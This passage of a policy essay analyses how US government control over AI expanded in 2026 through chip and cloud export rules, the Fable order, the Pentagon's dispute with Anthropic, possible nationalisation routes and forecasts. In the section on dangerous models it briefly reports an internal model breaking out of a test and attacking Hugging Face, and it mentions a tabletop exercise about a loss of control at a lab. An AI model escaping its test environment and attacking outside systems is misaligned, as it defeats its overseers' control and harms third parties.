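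Later rules tightened both sets of controls in October 2023 and December 2024. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) also set out new checks for chip factories and chip-packaging companies.

US officials did not at first restrict cloud computing. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best American chips, but they could apparently rent time on the same chips in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, and data centres there sold computing power to customers in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes the new US rule as a direct response to this trade.

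The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered there. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which is far less computing power than a frontier training cluster has.

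A data centre cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between linked sites. If a data centre does not give enough information about its customers, the bureau presumes that the exporter knew about the forbidden use. Data centres that already serve such customers on this scale have 90 days to get a licence. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence regardless of who will use them, unless the recipient has an American parent company and the supplier files reports.

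### Why the cloud rule looks like spillover

The official reason for the rule closely matches spillover caused by avoidance. The bureau wanted to ensure that existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements" in other countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI.) The rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls".

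The bureau's older guidance left the sale of computing capacity, like the remote use of software, outside export rules. The bureau later supported a bill to change this, the Remote Access Security Act, but Congress has not passed it. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale therefore doubts whether the bureau has the legal authority for everything in the rule.

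Rivalry with China motivated both the chip controls and the cloud rule, but the controls also helped bring about the rule. If Chinese companies had been free to buy the chips, they would have had much less reason to rent them in Malaysia, and the US government would have had no restriction to protect.

The bureau released the rule on 15 November, three days after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a cloud company that US officials were investigating. The rule is 132 pages long, so officials must have started writing it before the scandal broke. They may have released it sooner because of the scandal, or because Democrats had just won control of Congress and were expected to examine chip exports closely. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, not the bureau that enforces it, which WilmerHale sees as a sign that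 agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

Officials have also stretched the wording of an older rule. Since 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips abroad "for an entity" based in China. The bureau now says this phrase always covered data centres whose main remote user was a Chinese company, and it has told companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's claims about past deals contestable. British judges accepted a similar argument in 1880, when they ruled that a telephone was legally a telegraph, but no American court has yet ruled on the bureau's reading.

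### Models: a rule withdrawn and a letter sent

Export controls have not spread steadily from the cloud to models, and the published rules on models are looser now than when Biden left office. In January 2025 his administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and for the weights of some models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its control on weights.

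The Commerce Department had shown with its June 2026 letter about Fable that it could restrict a model without such a rule. The method came from chip controls, but the motive seems to have been separate, since there is no sign that officials restricted Fable to stop people from evading those controls.

The new rule may also affect models indirectly. According to Holland & Knight, an exporter has to consider whether a data centre's customer outside China is training models for a Chinese company or supplying models to one. The rule has no general exception for data centres that American companies run abroad. If an American lab served Chinese-owned businesses from a foreign data centre, its cloud provider could therefore need a licence for the chips. Control of the hardware would then give officials some say over who uses a model, a kind of spread along the supply chain that the shareholdings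 have not shown.

### Defence decisions in civilian markets

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic spread to civilian agencies within hours, when President Trump ordered them to stop using the company's technology. The supply-chain risk designation came later and did not cause this spread. Both decisions resulted from a failed negotiation over military use of Claude.

That negotiation had nothing to do with civilian work, and civilian agencies probably would not have dropped Claude that afternoon without the Pentagon's dispute. The defence dispute therefore spilled over to civilian agencies, but this depended on one presidential order rather than on any need the agencies had.

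The effect on private companies is easier to trace to the Pentagon, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told military contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic. The customers who pulled back included a partner that worked with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. But some of these customers may have been reacting to Trump's order, and the two announcements came too close together to separate their effects.

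The exclusion now applies only to defence procurement because a court blocked its wider use. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how far a defence decision would spread if courts did not intervene.

Officials have also cited defence needs as a reason for the government to own civilian companies. Lutnick reportedly told Pure Lithium's chief executive that the government needed control of the company so that the Pentagon and other agencies could use its batteries. Cato replies that the government could test the batteries and then let manufacturers compete to supply them. Cato's argument is stronger, because the Pentagon buys most of what it uses from companies it does not own. The government had a better case for taking a stake in MP Materials, which had the only rare-earth mine in the United States and needed a buyer that could survive a collapse in Chinese prices.

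The cloud rule also restricts commercial customers for military reasons. The bureau fears that rented chips could train models for weapons design or cyber-espionage, but the same chips can train a customer-service model. Officials have tried to separate the two uses by exempting systems that only recommend products or content, such as those in online shops. Systems that generate new content are not exempt, even if their purpose is harmless. A rule aimed at military uses will usually restrict civilian ones too when the same hardware can do both.

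### What more time would reveal

The record covers about a year and a half, one country and one president. The 43 deals are far from independent, because the same few officials arranged most of them and announced the nine quantum deals in a single week. Researchers cannot yet compare industries where the government already held stakes with similar industries where it did not, because the same administration was making decisions about all of them at once.

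A change of government would be the most useful test of what is causing any spread of state control. *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (Mueller, 2026) reports that progressive Democrats are already considering how they might use the stakes for their own goals after the 2028 election. Before then, the Democratic Congress that takes office in January is likely to investigate the deals, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News. If the next president sold the shares, Trump's enthusiasm would look like the main cause. But if a president with different aims kept them and used the same offices to buy into cloud companies or labs, the existing portfolio would be a much more likely cause.

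Even under Trump, a government stake in a frontier lab would be useful evidence about whether state control spreads, but its meaning would depend on the reason for it. If officials said they needed a lab to provide customers for Intel's factories, the stake would be spillover from chips. If they bought shares because a lab had asked for a favour, the purchase would fit the simpler pattern of trading help for equity. India and South Korea are already planning stakes in model developers, and neither plan depends on owning a chipmaker first.

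Better records would also help. Roytburg found that the government has no single list of what it owns, and that its stakes in private companies such as Vulcan and xLight do not appear in securities filings. A public register would show whether officials had an earlier deal in mind when they made a later one, if it gave the date of each first offer, the legal authority and the reason for choosing the company. Announcement dates can mislead because the talks behind a later announcement may have started first.

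The cloud rule will produce evidence sooner. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on a large scale have until about 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Their customers could rent fewer than 750 chips from each of several unconnected providers, or pay for access to finished American models instead of training their own. If the bureau then restricted these workarounds and cited evasion of the cloud rule, control would have spread twice for the same reason. The bureau might instead decide that the workarounds were too minor to justify another rule.

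## The likely order of steps after different events

In 2026, US officials who wanted something from an AI company usually asked first and used legal orders only if the company refused. OpenAI agreed to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and received no known order. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable and to accept the Pentagon's contract terms. It did neither, and in both cases the government acted against it within days. None of these steps gave the government ownership of a lab.

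### Four published sequences

At least four groups of writers have described how state control of AI might grow. In 2024 the governance researchers Cheng and Katzke listed 13 groups of policy levers, most of which range from light regulation to direct control. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional month-by-month account of an American lab called OpenBrain and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. *What Happens If America Nationalizes AI?*, an April 2026 article by Wong and Shroff in The Atlantic, sets out a range of outcomes. In June 2026 the Cairo Review described three stages of escalation.

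| Sequence | What it predicted | Events by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheng and Katzke** | Officials combine milder measures and take over a lab only as a last resort | Officials restricted access and approved customers, but took over no lab |
| **Kokotajlo and colleagues** | Pentagon contract in late 2026, talk of nationalisation in February 2027, possible merger of projects later | Pentagon contracts came in 2025; American and Chinese labs remain separate |
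| **Wong and Shroff** | Seizure is unlikely; utility-style rules, public stakes or emergency powers are more plausible | No seizure, price controls or public stake in a lab |
| **The Cairo Review** | Visibility, then conditional permission, then operational integration; seizure only if these fail | Parts of all three stages, but not in that order |

Cheng and Katzke expected the government to choose whichever levers met its security needs with acceptable legal and political consequences. That prediction fits the events of 2026 well, but almost any mild intervention would fit it, because they didn't say which group of levers would come first. *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development* points out that they also deliberately gave no probabilities.

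Two of their more specific ideas were less accurate. They thought Washington would avoid measures that held back American AI, but the Fable order took a leading American model offline. They also imagined the United States limiting its researchers' travel to stop rivals from recruiting them, but so far China has done this, not the United States.

In the scenario *AI 2027*, the Pentagon quietly hires a company called OpenBrain in late 2026 for cyber work, data analysis and research. In February 2027 officials learn how well OpenBrain's unreleased model can hack, and a staffer drafts a memo with options up to full nationalisation. The president's advisers warn that nationalisation would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", so he only adds security requirements to the contract. Chinese spies then steal the model, and military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team. According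 to a summary by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, in one of the two endings the government merges the leading American projects and centralises computing power.

Kokotajlo and colleagues foresaw that AI's hacking ability would get Washington's attention and that a lab would keep its best model from the public. Both happened with Mythos in April 2026, nine months earlier than in their scenario. They did not foresee a public fight over military terms. Their largest error so far concerns China. In the scenario, China's leader starts to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 and soon puts almost half the country's AI computing power behind one group. In reality, DeepSeek was raising private money that summer, and China's labs still compete. Kokotajlo and colleagues did warn that their uncertainty increases substantially after 2026.

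Wong and Shroff drew on a dozen conversations with former officials, policy experts and legal scholars. According to a digest by Claw Times, they concluded that full seizure, with researchers working in secure Pentagon facilities, was "in all likelihood not going to happen". They thought the government might instead regulate labs like electricity companies, by capping prices and guaranteeing access. The digest does not mention export licences, which officials used on Fable two months later.

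Their evidence for soft nationalisation included OpenAI's appointment of Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), to its board. This is weaker evidence than a government-appointed director would be, because OpenAI chose him after he had retired.

The stages in The Cairo Review work better as kinds of control than as a sequence. Visibility means reporting, testing and security requirements. Conditional permission means limits on who may use a model or when a lab may release it. Operational integration includes classified development and government direction of computing capacity. Events have not followed this order, since intelligence agencies were using Claude in 2024, well before officials restricted any release, and most testing is still voluntary.

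The essay also predicted that the Fable dispute would lead to a more formal review process with clearer authority. The White House finished a testing framework in August but has not published it, and Congress has passed no law. The essay was more accurate in suggesting that control would grow more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation.

### What could trigger the next step

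The Cairo Review names four events that could push Washington further:

- a model crosses a widely recognised threshold, for example in hacking or biology;
- officials learn too late about a major training run or deployment;
- the military comes to depend on frontier models;
- a rival makes a breakthrough, or finds a large loophole in controls on computing power.

Mythos was an early case of a model crossing a threshold. Chinese companies also found a loophole by renting American chips abroad, and the US government responded by restricting data centres rather than labs. A trigger can therefore lead to control of a layer of the supply chain other than the labs. The list leaves out the financial failure of a lab, though company failures in other industries have often led to public ownership.

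In the table, "seen" means the government has already taken the step with an AI lab. The other entries are conjecture, though some have precedents elsewhere.

| Event | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A model looks dangerous** | White House asks the lab to hold it back (seen) | Commerce Department requires an export licence (seen) | Commerce restores access as the lab adds safeguards and offers officials more access (seen) |
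| **A lab refuses military terms** | Defense secretary sets a deadline and threatens legal action (seen) | President and Pentagon exclude the lab (seen) | Pentagon turns to a rival (seen), or compels supply if no rival will do (conjecture) |
| **A lab runs out of money** | Commerce and other agencies find it customers and contracts (conjecture) | Commerce exchanges available funds for shares (conjecture) | Congress votes on a rescue, or a bankruptcy court sells the lab (conjecture) |
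| **War or cyber disaster** | White House and NSA ask labs for help and restrict risky models (conjecture) | Pentagon and Commerce put government work first (conjecture) | President allocates computing power between labs (conjecture) |

### A model that officials judge dangerous

The White House was already influencing access to Mythos before President Trump signed his June order on testing. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that Anthropic wanted to expand access from roughly 50 companies to 120, and that the White House objected on security grounds. Officials also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve its government customers, which the company denied. A security objection can therefore also protect the government's own access.

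With Fable, officials went from a request to an export letter in about a day. Leicht's *The Moonshot* calls export controls "the sharpest sword available" at short notice, even though the officials were concerned about cyber-security at home. The Commerce Department would probably use the same tool again, because it worked immediately and no court appears to have ruled against it. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns developers that, until Congress acts, the government can suspend their main products with little notice.

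The earliest public sign would be a lab announcing a launch and then limiting it to approved partners. A lab that suddenly asked users to prove their nationality might be preparing for an export order, or trying to make one less damaging. The process can stop before an order if the lab accepts a delay, as OpenAI did. After an order, the government can lift the controls if the lab fixes the problem. Commerce lifted the controls on Fable after 18 days, once Anthropic had built a new filter.

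Leicht observes in *Locked Down* that officials often partly undo such measures but "something usually sticks". Anthropic's promise to give the government earlier access to its models is one example.

Officials would have more trouble with a dangerous model that a lab had not released. Leicht cites an internal OpenAI model that broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An export licence could keep foreign employees away from such a model but would not stop the lab from running it. Officials would probably start by asking the lab to pause, as the NSA reportedly did with cryptography research. If the lab refused, officials would need a new law or an untested use of an old one. The clearest sign that control had reached this point would be a lab stopping a training run at the government's request.

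### A lab that refuses military terms

After excluding Anthropic, the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI, which announced a classified contract a day later. As long as a rival can do the work, officials have little reason to risk a court fight over the Defense Production Act (DPA). They would have more reason if every capable lab refused, or if one model were so much better at an urgent military task that they could not wait for a substitute. In either case, they would probably demand the existing model without its contractual limits before trying to make the lab retrain it.

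A new deadline for accepting the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause would be the obvious warning sign. Another would be officials claiming that the military cannot do without a model, which would help to justify compulsion. The dispute may also affect former Anthropic employees. According to Claw Times, The Washington Post reported that the White House forced the AI researcher Collin Burns out of a Commerce Department job days after he was hired, apparently because of his Anthropic background.

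A lab that accepts the terms could still face further demands. Trump has told defence contractors to stop buying back their shares and to limit their chief executives' pay, according to Bloomberg Government's *Creeping Control of Military Industry Unsettles Some Lawmakers* (2026). If a lab came to depend on military contracts, officials could make similar demands without owning any of its shares.

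The process could stop at several points. Negotiations can continue even after an exclusion, as the Pentagon and Anthropic showed by exchanging drafts after the designation. A court can block the measures, as one did in California, or Congress can narrow the laws behind them. Agencies may also use a model despite the dispute if it is useful enough, as the NSA and NASA reportedly did with Mythos.

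### A lab that runs out of money

OpenAI has postponed its plan to go public, according to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026). Companies postpone share sales for many reasons, so this is weak evidence of distress. Palantir's Alex Karp claims that OpenAI and Anthropic have started talking about government intervention because they want help with their finances and legal liabilities. He predicts that unless the government nationalises the labs, many of Palantir's customers will sue them.

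Karp's company competes with the labs for some business, which is a reason to discount his account of their motives. Public ownership also would not end lawsuits against a lab. If the government bought its shares, the lab would still owe the same damages unless Congress changed the law.

Officials would probably start with measures that need no new money from Congress. Agencies could sign long contracts with the lab or pay in advance, and the commerce secretary could call potential customers, as he did for Intel after the government took its stake. Exchanging public money for shares would be harder than it was with Intel, which had grants to convert. If those measures failed, Congress could vote on a rescue or leave the lab to a bankruptcy court.

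If the lab went bankrupt, officials would have another way to influence who owned it. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which the Treasury chairs, could object to a foreign buyer, and the president could block the sale. The government would then help decide the lab's future without buying it, much as Beijing did with Manus.

A rescue looks politically difficult. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to take over AI companies but, like Schneier and Sanders, opposes bailing out their owners. Some Republicans dislike public ownership altogether, so the Congress that takes office in January might reject a rescue on terms like Intel's.

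Even so, financial collapse is the event most likely to lead to outright public ownership, because the shares would be cheap and their owners would have little bargaining power. Missed payments to cloud companies or a request for federal loan guarantees would be much stronger signs of trouble than a delayed share sale. The process would stop if a private buyer appeared, and the government could later sell any shares it had bought, as it did with AIG.

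Great financial success for AI companies could also lead to demands for nationalisation. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation told The Atlantic that "some kind of nationalization becomes potentially imperative" if a few AI companies end up running most of the economy. Fortune reported in June that technology companies had cut more than 142,000 jobs in 2026, and that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about a fifth from its 2024 peak. AI caused only some of those losses, and they are far from the situation Hammond describes, but further losses would strengthen the case for a public share of the profits.

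### A war or a cyber disaster

The United States fought a war with Iran in 2026 without taking over an AI lab, so war alone is not enough to cause a takeover. A war over Taiwan would put far more pressure on the government because it could cut off most of the world's supply of advanced chips. Computing power already in the United States would become scarce, and officials would have a strong reason to decide who used it.

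US officials would probably begin with priority orders. In *AI 2027*, the Pentagon gives its OpenBrain contract a "DX" rating, the highest priority under the Defense Production Act system, which puts an order ahead of nearly all others. If priority orders did not free enough capacity, the president could try to allocate computing power directly, which is the route to a single project that Hastings-Woodhouse describes.

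In a war, a takeover could come quite late. President Wilson took over the congested railways more than eight months after the United States entered the First World War. If the same pattern held for AI, officials would take over data centres after cloud companies had failed to deliver enough computing power.

After a major cyberattack, the government's response would depend largely on whom officials blamed. If criminals had used an American model, the Commerce Department might restrict it as it restricted Fable. If a foreign state had attacked with its own AI, the NSA would want the best American models for defence and might ask the labs for more capacity. In the first hours, officials might not know who was responsible and could take both steps.

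Two exercises have tested how people respond to such uncertainty. In *Responding to the Unknown*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier lab, then saw signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and the possible discovery of artificial general intelligence. They had studied IST's research on AI risks beforehand, which may have made them quicker to suspect the AI than real officials would be.

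RAND simulated a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. Participants played its members, discussed options from their staffs and recommended a response. Four runs of a single scenario can show which questions officials would ask early, but not how likely nationalisation is. The options that staff present also affect what participants recommend.

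In a crisis, the public might first notice that commercial customers were losing computing capacity or waiting much longer for it. DX ratings on cloud contracts and compulsory security vetting at labs would be clearer signs of government control. The government could give up some of that control once the emergency ended, especially if Congress had set an end date, as it did for the wartime telephone takeover.

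### How Beijing would probably respond

If Washington restricted another dangerous model, Beijing would probably restrict only the Chinese models with the most dangerous abilities and keep promoting the rest. Chinese officials discussed limiting foreign access to the country's best models after Mythos, but American restrictions also help Chinese open-weight models win users abroad, as The Cairo Review argues.

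A second American dispute over military terms would give Beijing a reason to stop its own labs from refusing military work. It could do this through private instructions, so outsiders might see no change. The bankruptcy of an American lab would worry Beijing much less. Chinese companies might try to hire the lab's researchers, and state funds could reassure investors in Chinese labs.

A war over Taiwan would probably bring the fastest and harshest response, with governments limiting foreign users, compelling access to models and taking control of computing power at the same time. This is mostly conjecture, because the public evidence so far shows only the talks about foreign access.

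### How each side can misread the other

Anthropic has placed software engineers inside the NSA to help with cyber operations against China, according to The Cairo Review. Chinese analysts treat this and the Pentagon dispute as proof that Washington will not let a company's values limit national security. They have a point about the government's aims, but Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's terms, sued and won one of its two cases, which a company under full military control could not have done.

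American analysts can make a similar mistake if they treat state investors and party committees in Chinese labs as evidence that the military already runs them. DeepSeek's founder, for example, can outvote the state. Partial control is still worrying because it could expand quickly in a crisis.

Such mistakes can make each side's fears come true. For example, if Washington responded to a cyberattack by moving a new model into classified use to help defend hospitals and power grids, Beijing might conclude that the lab that built it had become a weapons project and give the military priority on Chinese computing power. American officials would then have evidence that a rival had combined its AI with its armed forces, one of the triggers for tighter control in the United States.

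Comparisons with nuclear weapons increase the risk. Leading AI executives have used them to argue for safety rules, but Chinese officials who think the labs and Washington already work closely together may take the comparisons as statements of government intent. Jensen Huang of Nvidia rejects the comparison, saying that he recommends his chips to his family but doesn't recommend atomic bombs to anybody. He profits from looser controls on chips, but he is right that they have many civilian uses.

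Direct contact could correct some of these errors. Chris Lehane of OpenAI has suggested an international body for AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that might include China. Axios reported in September that the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that after Trump and Xi met in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In the hours after a cyberattack, the incident channel could be more useful than a general agreement, if officials on both sides trusted it enough to use it.

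### Forecasts of a government-led project

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, brought together six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy for a three-hour online workshop. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes the results. Participants made private estimates, saw one another's reasoning and some historical data, discussed their disagreements and then revised their estimates.

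Workshop participants considered an AI system that would make leading research teams ten times faster at improving algorithms. They had to assume that someone in the United States built the first such system by the end of 2035, then estimate the chance that a government-led project would build and acquire it. A project counted as government-led only if officials decided when to start and stop development and obtained the finished model for their own use. No intervention in 2026 is known to have met both conditions.

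On average, participants put the chance at 34 per cent. The policy experts averaged 40 per cent and the forecasters 28. Participants also gave ranges for where they thought an ideal forecaster's answer would fall, and these averaged 11 to 61 per cent. The 34 per cent breaks down as follows:

| Form of project | Probability |
|---|---|
| Government coordinates two or more labs | 14% |
| One private lab signs a voluntary contract | 9% |
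| A government lab does all the work | 4% |
| A private lab's project moves to a government lab partway through | 4% |
| Government legally compels one private lab | 3% |

The workshop called only the fourth of these "nationalisation", so the 4 per cent chance participants gave it leaves out other forms of state takeover. If the government seized a lab before the final project began, the project would count as a government lab, and if it merged several labs, they would count as a consortium. If it seized the model after training, the event would not count as a government-led project. Much of the 34 per cent could qualify as nationalisation under a broader definition that includes taking over the owners' decisions, though the voluntary contracts probably would not.

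Participants also saw data on 35 earlier American innovations. The government had led 78 per cent of the very expensive projects but only 23 per cent of the past AI developments, so a forecast depends heavily on which past projects are used for comparison. With all five categories of innovation weighted equally, the organisers' model gave a 59 per cent chance of a government-led project, with a range of 21 to 88 per cent. Most participants raised their estimates slightly after seeing the data.

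Four participants thought the government would prefer to support private companies, and four thought it would move too slowly to lead the first such project. Five said a military adversary's advances would make legal compulsion more likely. These reasons are probably more useful than the exact percentages, which come from 11 people and predate the Fable order and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

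In 2025 the forecasting website Metaculus gave a 13 per cent chance that a government project would develop "transformative AI". That figure isn't directly comparable with the workshop's 34 per cent, because the two questions define the technology and the government's role differently.

Prediction markets, where people bet money on events, can be unreliable when few people trade, because one modest bet can move the price and nobody may find it worthwhile to correct a mistake. For example, a market might put the chance of nationalisation within a year at 4 per cent when the true chance is 1 per cent. A trader could pay 96 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if nationalisation does not happen. But that would earn at most about 4.2 per cent, less than a safe bond paying 4.5 per cent, so the market's estimate could stay too high all year. Traders may also disagree about whether a 5 per cent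 public stake or an export order counts as nationalisation. The price would then partly reflect how they expect the market's operator to settle the question.
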